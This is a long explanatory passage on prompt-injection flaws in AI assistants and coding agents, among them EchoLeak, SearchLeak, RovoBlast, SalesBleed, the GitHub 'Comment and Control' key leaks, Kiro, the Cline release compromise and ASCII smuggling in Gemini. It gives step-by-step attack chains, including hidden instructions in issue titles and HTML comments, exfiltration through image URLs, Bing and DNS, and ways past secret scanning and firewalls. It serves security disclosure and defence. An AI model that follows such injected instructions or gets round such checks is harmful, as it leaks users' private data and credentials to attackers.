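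Both teams present EchoLeak as a first. Ravia calls it the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application that did concrete damage without relying on specific behaviour by the victim. That last condition excludes Rehberger's image leaks from ChatGPT, which needed no click but did require the victim to give ChatGPT a hostile page or text. Zenity, another security company, points out that its technology chief, Michael Bargury, had demonstrated attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat conference in 2024, including data theft during ordinary use. Reddy and Gujral contrast EchoLeak with earlier attacks that had caused no confirmed breach, but EchoLeak caused none either.

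### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happens in the third step. Ravia defines it as a situation in which an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In Ravia's view, an email from outside an organisation should not be able to relate to privileged data from inside it.

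Ravia compares the model to a suid program on Unix, which runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. A user who isn't allowed to read a file can get such a program to read it for them. A program used this way is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing records. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, saw no new pattern and no need for a new term, because every prompt injection depends on the model treating all its input as one text.

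Ravia bases the case for a narrower name on the history of memory errors. "Buffer overflow" covers many errors in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Some of these happen on the stack, a region that programs use to keep track of their functions. Giving those errors a separate name helped engineers develop a specific defence, the stack canary, which is a value placed in memory so that the program can detect when something has overwritten it.

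"Scope violation" is a narrower term than "confused deputy". A confused deputy can misuse any authority it has, such as permission to send mail or run a command, and software can check each action as it happens. In a scope violation, the private document is already in the model's input. Copilot checked the employee's permission when it fetched the document, but nothing checks again when the email influences what the model does with that document. A defence has to separate the email from the document before they reach the model, or track which of them influenced the answer.

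Reddy and Gujral recommend never placing external email directly beside a user's internal documents and question. They also suggest putting tags around external text and instructing the model to give it no authority. But this depends on the model following the instruction, and Ye and colleagues found that models readily confuse the roles assigned to text.

The definition is hard to apply when building products, though. An employee who asks Copilot to answer a customer's email wants it to combine outside text with inside data, such as the customer's order. This differs from EchoLeak in what the employee agreed to, which Copilot has to infer from a short request. The term describes where the confusion occurs but doesn't solve the problem David C raised of how to limit a deputy that can't tell whose instructions it is following.

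### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 and published the judgements behind the score as a vector, which GCVE (2025) reproduces. The first half, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, describes how an attacker carries out the attack, and the second half, S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, describes the damage. Each pair, such as AV:N, is the answer to a fixed question, and CVSS version 3.1 assigns most of the answers a number.

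| Question | Microsoft's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | None | 0 |

"Scope changed" means that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component to something under a different security authority. The formula first combines the three losses:

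1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

For a changed scope, this gives an impact of

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

The four values at the top of the table give the exploitability, a measure of how easily someone can carry out the attack:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The score is then

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.29

which CVSS rounds up to 9.3. Anything from 9.0 is critical.

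Suppose the employee had to click, as in Aim Labs' version with a link. User interaction becomes "required", with a value of 0.62 instead of 0.85. Exploitability falls to about 2.835, and the score to

1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) ≈ 8.16

or 8.2 after rounding up. One click thus lowers EchoLeak from critical to high.

Other judgements can affect the score just as much. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, scored the same flaw 7.5 because it considered the scope unchanged and saw no loss of integrity. Changing only the scope in Microsoft's vector gives 8.2, the same score as adding a click. Microsoft and NIST agreed on how the attack worked and what it stole, but disagreed on whether Copilot and the company's data belong to one security authority, which matters because the model mixes text from both sides.

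Microsoft's full vector also accounts for the official fix and the lack of a proven exploit, which lower the score to 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same vector and two scores for another Copilot flaw, from October 2025.

The formula doesn't include how often an attack works. EchoLeak succeeded only if the employee asked a suitable question, Copilot retrieved the email, and the model followed the email's instructions. The nearest field is attack complexity, which is "low" if the attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. EchoLeak would score 7.5 if its attack complexity were "high". An attack that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts could both be rated "high".

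A low success rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because email is cheap. If an attack works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who writes to 300 employees has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. CISA captures part of this risk in a separate assessment, which records whether attackers can automate an attack, and it marked EchoLeak as automatable. A better classifier could likewise make Copilot considerably safer without changing the CVSS score.

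EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its estimate for EchoLeak in November 2026 was about 7 per cent, higher than for roughly 94 per cent of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers a year and a half earlier.

### Microsoft's defences in July 2025

A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft described its defences against indirect injection. It divided them into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but considers deterministic detection of injections an open research problem. It therefore aims to design products in which a successful injection does no harm.

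To prevent injections, Microsoft relies on carefully written system prompts and on Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Microsoft can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text, and it instructs the model not to obey anything marked this way. To detect injections, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks. These defenses are all probabilistic, so an injection can still get past them.

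The deterministic defences limit the damage. Companies can label sensitive files and bar Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images and certain untrusted links, and says it looks for variants when someone reports one. If Microsoft can't make an action safe in other ways, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

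EchoLeak had already shown that a deterministic guarantee, like the one in this plan, covers only the cases its programmers thought of. Copilot's link filter was deterministic, and it let reference-style links through every time.

Microsoft was also studying more ambitious defences. Its public contest to break defences against injection drew more than 800 participants and produced over 370,000 prompts for other researchers to use. Another project, FIDES, applies information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it. This comes closer to what Ravia wanted, because a text's origin would still limit what the program could do after the model had read it.

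### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In August 2025 the data security company Varonis told Microsoft about another attack, on the consumer version of Copilot, Copilot Personal. A link to Copilot could contain a prompt in a part of the address called the q parameter, and Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. In the first test that Varonis' *Reprompt* describes, Copilot's safeguards stopped it from sending the user's name to an outside server. But the safeguards were strongest on the first attempt, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, so the researchers had Copilot perform each action twice.

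Copilot leaked the data through web addresses that it opened. The attacker could keep extracting data after the victim closed the chat, and the demonstration obtained the user's name, location and details from earlier chats. Microsoft included a fix in its monthly security updates for January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*.

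A prompt in a link is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect injection, because an outsider wrote it but the product puts it where the user's own message belongs. Spotlighting is therefore a poor defense against it, since Copilot has no reason to mark the user's own request as outside text. Microsoft's other principle, consent, would have been more useful. If Copilot had shown the prompt and waited for the user to send it, clicking the link would not have been enough to run it.

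Varonis then found that the same entry worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches company mail, meetings and files. This attack is SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, which some websites confuse with EchoLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's site, and Copilot runs the prompt in its q parameter.
2. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and puts the title of an email, which may contain a login code, into the address of an image.
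3. The page displays the answer as it arrives. Microsoft's software turns any HTML in the answer into harmless sample code, but only once the answer is complete, so the browser has already requested the image.
4. The content security policy permits the request because it goes to Bing. Bing's image search fetches the picture from the address in the request, which is on the attacker's server and contains the title.

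The timing problem resembles the one that Legit Security suspected in GitLab Duo a year earlier, and the data leaves as it did in EchoLeak, but through Bing instead of Teams. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Ravia had published with EchoLeak, yet Microsoft missed this route when it searched for variants, or at least had not closed it. Varonis advises companies to check permitted domains for any service that fetches addresses on request, and to sanitise a model's output as the page displays it.

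Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a CVE number on 4 June 2026, as The Next Web reported, and had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published on 15 June. Microsoft rated it critical on its own severity scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while NIST's database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). NIST's vector for EchoLeak would also score 6.5 with a click and 7.5 without one, though other vectors produce the same numbers. Adding a click to Microsoft's own vector for EchoLeak gives 8.2, so the click explains only part of the difference between Microsoft's scores of 9.3 for EchoLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak, two attacks that stole similar data.

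### RovoBlast and the exit that stayed open

The same kind of link worked against Rovo, an assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for sharing documents. Rovo can also search connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how the link supplies a prompt through a parameter called rovoChatPrompt, and Rovo gave no warning that the prompt had come from a link. Data can then leave through Rovo's web access, in particular through a tool called ResearchAgent that can visit a series of websites without asking the user.

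The demonstration in the bug bounty report used a request for help identifying a bird in a picture, with an instruction to complete the picture's address with private data before opening it. It included no instruction to send anything to anyone. Varonis writes that RovoBlast did not need Reprompt's trick of repeating each request, although the sample prompt in the bounty report includes an instruction to make every call twice.

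*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by loacker, includes a timeline that begins on 4 November 2025. Atlassian accepted the report on 6 January 2026, paid $6,000, and deployed a fix on 8 July. Text in a link's `rovoChatPrompt` parameter no longer runs as a prompt.

This closed the entry point, but Rovo could still send data out. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a separate attack that the security company had reported on 23 May. A user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and Confluence documents to an address on the attacker's server and opens it. Turning off web search for the whole organisation would not have prevented this, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses. The attack still worked when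 PromptArmor published in August, after more than two months without a substantive answer from Atlassian.

OpenAI restricts the addresses that ChatGPT may open automatically, but Atlassian had no check on addresses that Rovo built itself. Such a check would have stopped data from getting out in both attacks, whereas the fix to the link parameter protects only against prompts in links.

Varonis divides attacks of this kind into three stages, "Enter, Evade, Escape", and presents them as an addition to Willison's lethal trifecta. It argues that an assistant can leak data without direct internet access, as SearchLeak did through the browser and Bing. Willison already counts loading an image as outside communication, so his trifecta also covers SearchLeak. The "Evade" stage is the useful addition, because the trifecta leaves out defences and so cannot show which of them failed.

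### SalesBleed and a repaired filter

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Agentforce platform lets companies run agents on their sales records. Many companies have a public web form for people who want to hear from the sales team, and Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a record. Anyone can therefore write text that an agent will later read.

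In July 2025, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, an attack through this form. The Hacker News (2025) gives its CVSS score as 9.4. By 8 September, Salesforce had begun enforcing a list of trusted web addresses that agents could send output to. It also regained control of an expired domain, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

A year later, Zenity Labs bypassed that list. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attack, called SalesBleed, started with hidden instructions in the same web form. When an agent processed the record during normal work, it looked up customer companies' names and deal sizes. The data then left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses.

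A DNS lookup can carry data because the owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name within it. If stolen text is part of such a name, looking up the name sends the text to that server, even if no page or image loads. Nobody at the victim's company had to click anything, and the attacker never logged in to Salesforce.

Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce finished repairing the filter on 18 August. The repair blocked the route by which data got out, but a public form must still accept text from strangers. Zenity's demonstration took only company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could also reach other customer records, so the possible loss depended on the permissions each company had given its agent.

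## Coding agents on GitHub that took orders from issues and pull requests

Like the companies that use Salesforce's web form, open-source projects want to hear from strangers. On GitHub, anyone with a free account can report a problem in an issue or propose a change to a public project's code in a pull request. Both have a title and a description, and other users can comment on them.

Reading all this takes a lot of a maintainer's time, so some projects have an agent read it first. They often run the agent through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a programmed series of steps, called a workflow, whenever a chosen event occurs. For example, when someone opens an issue, a workflow can start an agent on a temporary machine and have it label the issue and post a reply.

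That machine usually holds secret keys. The agent needs an API key, which lets it use an AI company's model at the project's expense, and a GitHub token, which lets it post comments or change code. GitHub hides these keys from the public and typically passes them to the machine as environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. If the agent can run commands, it can read the keys too. The setup then meets all three conditions of Willison's trifecta, since the keys are private, strangers write the issues, and anyone can read the agent's comments.

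By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, the copy of a project where outsiders normally prepare their changes. Some projects override this safeguard, and it does not apply to workflows triggered by issues.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026), which describes attacks that made three widely used coding agents on GitHub leak keys. Guan named the method after "command and control", the security term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. The attacker uses GitHub as this channel, writing instructions in an issue or pull request and collecting the stolen keys from what the agent posts, so the attack needs no outside server. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan test the method on the second and third agents.

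### A pull request title read by Claude

Claude Code Security Review is an action, a ready-made step that a project can add to its workflows. It has Anthropic's model Claude check pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan's attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opens a pull request with instructions in its title.
2. The action copies the title into Claude's prompt without checking it.
3. Claude runs the commands that the title asks for. One of them lists the programs running on the machine together with their environment variables, which include the Anthropic API key and the GitHub token.
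4. Claude puts the list in its report as though it were a security finding.
5. The action posts the report as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker can read it.

The keys also appeared in the workflow's log. Guan considers the log the stealthier route, because few people read it and an attacker could collect the keys there without leaving them in the conversation.

Two of Anthropic's design choices made this possible. The action started Claude without limiting its tools, and it gave Claude's process all the machine's environment variables, including keys that a code review should not need.

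Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4, and it paid $100 in November. It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but added security advice to the documentation and blocked the command that had listed the programs.

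Guan objects that another common command reads the same variables, and recommends allowing only the tools a review needs instead of banning dangerous commands one at a time. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not retry the full attack after the repair. The claim that the repair is inadequate is therefore a prediction, though a plausible one, since Claude could still run other commands.

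### Gemini and the false trusted section

Google's Gemini CLI Action runs the Gemini model in a project's issue workflows and builds its prompt from an issue's title, description and comments. The researchers opened an issue with instructions in the title, then added comments that pushed the model further. They disguised part of their text as a section of trusted content and placed it after the genuine material. Gemini followed that text instead of its safety instructions and posted its own API key as a comment on the public issue. Anyone who saw the comment could have used Gemini at the project's expense.

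The action used only text to show the model which material was trusted, and a stranger could imitate that text, much as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Google accepted the report and paid $1,337, crediting Guan and four others. Guan and SecurityWeek give that figure, though The Next Web calls the sum undisclosed. Neither Guan nor The Next Web gives a date for the report. To address the attack, Google added what Guan calls "guardrail prompts" to the system prompt but didn't change the agent's tools. The added instructions may make the attack fail more often, but the original attack succeeded by overriding instructions of the same kind.

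### Copilot and the invisible comment

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has its own coding agent, Copilot. A user assigns an issue to Copilot, which writes the code and opens a pull request. GitHub had added three protections in ordinary software that the other two agents lacked, and Guan bypassed all of them.

The attacker opens an issue that asks for help with debugging. Below the request, the attacker adds further instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. A maintainer sees only the harmless request and assigns the issue to Copilot, which receives the whole text. Copilot lists the programs on its machine with their environment variables, encodes the list as a string of ordinary characters, and saves it in a file. It then opens a pull request containing the file, which the attacker downloads and decodes.

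| Protection | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment filter | Keeps secrets out of the shell in which Copilot runs commands | Other programs on the machine still had the secrets, and the shell could list their variables |
| Secret scanning | Finds tokens in Copilot's changes before it uploads them | The scanner looked for the first few characters of a GitHub token, which the encoding disguised |
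| Network firewall | Lets the machine contact only approved sites | The file went to GitHub, which has to be an approved site |

The decoded file contained four credentials. The attack was not fully automatic, because a person had to assign the issue, but a careful maintainer would have seen nothing suspicious on the page.

GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the issue was known, posed no significant risk and could not be reproduced. Guan then extracted the environment filter from Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had tried to keep these secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still called the exposure an "architectural limitation". It said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further but did not name a specific fix.

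### Whether the companies should have warned users

None of the three companies published an advisory for these flaws or assigned them CVE numbers, according to The Next Web. Anthropic came closest with the new section in its documentation.

Guan's main complaint concerns people who use old versions. Many projects pin their workflows to a specific version of an action so that a faulty or hijacked update cannot reach them automatically, but they also miss fixes until someone changes the version number. An advisory gives them a reason to change it, and vulnerability scanners can flag the old version once the vulnerability has a CVE number.

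This applies to Anthropic, which fixed the problem by changing the action's code, so a project that had pinned an earlier version continued to run Claude with the dangerous command available. Google also releases its action in numbered versions, so its users are in a similar position. Updating alone would not have been enough, because neither fix limited the agent to the tools it needed. An advisory would also have had to tell users to restrict the agent's tools and to keep secrets out of workflows that strangers can start. A project that set up the action months earlier has little reason to reread the documentation, even though Anthropic could argue that such advice belongs there.

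A company that hosts its own product can argue that customers have nothing to install because it repairs the flaw for everyone at once. Of the three agents, this fits only Copilot, whose runtime GitHub controls. Even for Copilot, the argument holds only if a repair exists, and GitHub had described only work in progress. A later repair also wouldn't recover keys already stolen. Guan advises projects to search issues they have assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, which they would be unlikely to do unless told about the flaw. Hosting doesn't rule out a public record either, since Microsoft had assigned EchoLeak a CVE number even though it repaired that flaw entirely on its own servers.

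Companies can also argue that the customer chose a dangerous setup, and Anthropic has the best case. GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so an outsider could normally attack only a project that had overridden that default. Anthropic also says openly that it did not design the action to withstand injection. But Anthropic started Claude with unrestricted tools, and it rated the flaw critical.

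The argument is weaker for Google, because its action is designed to read issues and anyone can write an issue on a public project. It is weakest for GitHub. Customers choose which issues to assign to Copilot, but GitHub's page hides the text that Copilot will follow. GitHub also built three protections for the keys, which gave customers reason to think it had taken responsibility for them.

The Next Web partly attributes the silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This is a weak excuse, because the CVE rules already forbid refusing a number solely because a product is AI, and Google published an advisory for the same action nine days after Guan's post. That advisory covered a separate problem, in which a malicious settings file could run commands on the machine before the agent's sandbox started, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) explains. GitHub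 Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. It received a CVE number on 24 June, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits two other researchers, Elad Meged and Devansh Batham.

Google could describe that flaw as an error in particular versions and name the versions that fixed it. Guan's finding is harder to fit into an advisory because a differently worded injection may still work against the fixed version. That may explain why the companies treated such reports differently, but it also means that users have to do more to protect themselves after a fix, so they have a greater need for a warning.

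### Amazon Kiro and an uneven record of bulletins

Amazon's handling of Kiro shows that a company can publish one injection flaw and not another. Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent that developers install on their own computers. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI products, found that a hostile project could make Kiro send out private files.

AVID's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection and Kiro Powers* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, describes an attack in which the attacker puts instructions in a folder's name. The victim has to open the project through its workspace file, which tells Kiro which folders to load, and then send the agent a message. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that any message will do. The agent follows the instructions by reading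 a private file and writing its contents into Kiro's settings. Powers, a feature that gives the agent extra tools and guidance, then uses the altered settings to send the contents to the attacker's site.

In this attack, the agent edits a setting, and another part of the program makes the web request, so a check on the agent's own web access could miss the leak. Kiro lets developers mark a project as untrusted, but the attack worked in those projects too.

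According to Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection and Kiro Powers*, the company reported the flaw on 11 December 2025. Amazon fixed it in the update of 15 January 2026, and the details became public on 27 August. By then, anyone who updated Kiro regularly had been safe from this flaw for seven months. The flaw has no CVE number. Amazon told The Hacker News that it recommends installing the latest version. This is sound advice, but it doesn't explain the risk of using an older version.

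Amazon had published a bulletin about a different flaw that it fixed in the same release. The bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026), describes how the name of a colour theme could carry a script into Kiro's agent window. Developers who updated because of that bulletin were also protected against Mindgard's attack, though they had no way of knowing.

Amazon also publishes security bulletins about prompt injection. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced CVE-2026-10591, a flaw that let crafted instructions make Kiro write to files whose commands run when a developer opens the folder. It scored 8.8. An earlier bulletin (AWS, 2025) covered another injection attack on Kiro, which Rehberger had reported on the day Kiro was released. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* notes that this attack received no CVE number. Rehberger received no bounty because Amazon had no public programme for such research.

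All three flaws with bulletins let an attacker run code on the developer's computer, whereas the one Mindgard found only sent data out. Amazon may issue bulletins only for flaws that let an attacker run code, but four cases are too few to be sure, and the company has not explained its choice. The difference could be small for the victim, because a private file on a developer's computer may well contain a password or key that gives access to other systems.

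### How an issue title could reach Cline's releases

Guan and Mindgard attacked these products to test them. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, after a similar flaw exposed the project's publishing tokens. Cline's extension for code editors had passed 5 million installs. The project also offers a command-line version through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

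On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledged that this amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, sets out how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's releases:

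1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper package before it continues.
2. The workflow puts the title into the prompt, and Claude installs the package. The package's address appears to belong to Cline but leads to the attacker's fork.
3. A script in the package runs during installation, before Claude has a chance to inspect it. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows share to save time. Once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub immediately deletes the files that have gone unused longest.
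4. The script saves altered files under the names of the deleted ones.
5. That night, a separate workflow that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files, and the attacker's code runs there.
6. The code copies the tokens with which Cline publishes its software.

The model is involved only in the second step. The maintainers had restricted the issue workflow so that it could read the project's code but not change it, and had given it no publishing tokens, but they overlooked the cache it shared with the release workflow. Cline also required a maintainer's approval for regular releases, but the tokens for test versions could publish regular versions too, so someone with a stolen token could skip the approval.

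Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email, and tried three more times over the next five weeks. Nobody at Cline gave a substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan ran only the beginning of the attack, in a copy of Cline's project and with a private API key. Claude installed the package every time. For the rest, Khan relied on Cline's workflow files and on experience of the same cache technique in other projects. The evidence for a real attack comes from different sources and has gaps between the steps:

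| Step | What Khan tested | Evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude install a package | Worked in every attempt, in a copy of the project | Someone posted a similar title on the real project on 28 January |
| Altered files enter the cache | Not tested on Cline | Several nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own cache-attack tool |
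| The attacker copies the publishing tokens | Not tested on Cline | On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working tokens |
| The attacker publishes an altered version | Not tested on Cline | Someone did so on 17 February |

Michael Bargury, who had shown attacks on Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, provided the evidence for the first step. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue's author used the account name "glthub-actions", with an l in place of the first i in "github", and had copied the title from a test project that Khan had left public. The attempt came 12 days before Khan's post, so the post cannot have prompted it. By then, Cline had had a report of the flaw for almost four weeks.

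Bargury concludes that the same person stole the token and published the altered version. This is likely, but Bargury could not recover the script that the issue's title led to, and Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, not the proven one. Nobody has publicly identified the person. Bargury suspects the person was a bug bounty hunter, because the day before, the same account had tried a different attack on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests.

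Cline could still have prevented the release. When its staff replaced their tokens on 9 February, they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Khan passed on the anonymous warning, and Cline answered that it had revoked all the old tokens. Its staff had checked a management page that showed no active npm tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package. The program itself was unchanged. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. It found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions and says nobody took user data.

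The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a report by grith.ai. The number of affected people may be lower than that title suggests, because automated systems also download packages and some computers may have downloaded this one more than once.

Cline's advisory, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low, has no CVE number, and notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the package as malicious code, and Bargury thought the severity should be as high as possible. Cline's rating is defensible if it covers only what the 4,000 downloads did, although an agent with full access to a computer is more than a nuisance if the owner never asked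 for it. The rating is far too low for the flaw itself, because the person with the token could have shipped any program.

Anyone who installed the latest version of Cline during those eight hours also got OpenClaw, while developers who had pinned an earlier version avoided the altered one. Pinning is therefore a sensible precaution, but it also kept projects from receiving Anthropic's fix. People who pin versions need a warning when keeping the old one becomes more dangerous than updating.

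### Evidence of criminal use

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents, but this does not show how often such attacks succeed. The Next Web describes a case in which attackers changed the order approval limit in a purchasing agent's memory from $10,000 to $500,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article names neither the company nor the date, which makes the story hard to check.

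The public record contains little evidence of crime involving the better-documented flaws. CISA's June assessment of the Gemini CLI flaw recorded no exploitation. The Cline attacker did break in but installed a harmless program, which fits a demonstration better than a theft.

Such records probably miss some attacks. A thief's use of a stolen API key looks much like the owner's, and the project may never connect the charges with an issue that an agent read weeks earlier. The issue may also be gone. In Cline's case, the issue's author closed it after about five minutes and changed the title to "user error".

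## Reports that Google and Microsoft declined to treat as vulnerabilities

GitHub first dismissed Guan's report about Copilot as a known issue, then reopened it and paid. Google and Microsoft have rejected other reports and have not publicly reversed those decisions. Google's refusal of a report about Gemini is harder to defend than Microsoft's refusal of four reports about Copilot, because the attack on Gemini can mislead someone other than the attacker.

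### Invisible text in a calendar invitation

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that most programs don't display. The block has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, so anyone can write invisible sentences with it. A language model receives these characters even when the screen doesn't show them, and some models can read them. Researchers call the trick ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the block copies. Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* that the trick undermines human approval as a safeguard, because a person can forward or approve a text without seeing all of it.

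Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tried the technique on six assistants in 2025. In one test, the visible part of a prompt asked Google's assistant Gemini for five random words, but the invisible part contained an instruction to print "FireTail" instead, and Gemini did so. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, Gemini's software passed every character to the model, including those not shown on screen.

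That test affected nobody except the tester, but the calendar attack has a victim:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with the visible title "Meeting", followed by more text in tag characters.
2. The victim's calendar shows only "Meeting".
3. The victim asks Gemini about the event, and Gemini receives the hidden text too.
4. Gemini repeats the hidden text as fact.

In the mildest version, Gemini told the victim that the meeting was optional. In another, which Markopoulos describes in a post as vict0ni, Gemini named Barack Obama as the organiser and gave a link chosen by the attacker. The victim did not have to accept the invitation first. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) also mentions a demonstration in which an invisible instruction made Gemini recommend a malicious site for buying a cheap phone.

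FireTail also warned that hidden commands in an email could make an assistant search the inbox and send out contact details, according to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*. Sending out those details would be exfiltration, but the calendar and shopping demonstrations only changed what Gemini told the user.

### Google's answer

FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025. Google replied that it would take no action, and FireTail published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google explaining its decision by saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking people into harming themselves) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

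FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, answered that removing a way to deceive people does make them safer. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* also reports that Snider advised organisations to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar.

Google's description fits the demonstrations, since the attacker gained nothing unless the victim believed Gemini and acted on what it said. But in an ordinary invitation, the victim can see the lie beside the real sender's address. With hidden text, the victim sees a harmless invitation and gets the lie from Gemini, which they have more reason to trust.

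Google's claim about the fix is partly right too. An attacker who can't use tag characters can still write in white letters, as the stranger did in the email to Ines. But removing the characters would be easy, because ordinary code can delete them whatever the text means. Their main remaining use is in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, and a filter could let those three sequences through.

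ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude already appeared to remove the characters, while DeepSeek and Grok were vulnerable, as Gemini was. Amazon had published detailed guidance on the problem, and its engineers described such protections as fundamental rather than optional. FireTail had a commercial interest in the subject because it built a detector for smuggled text, but the filters at Google's competitors suggest that the concern was genuine.

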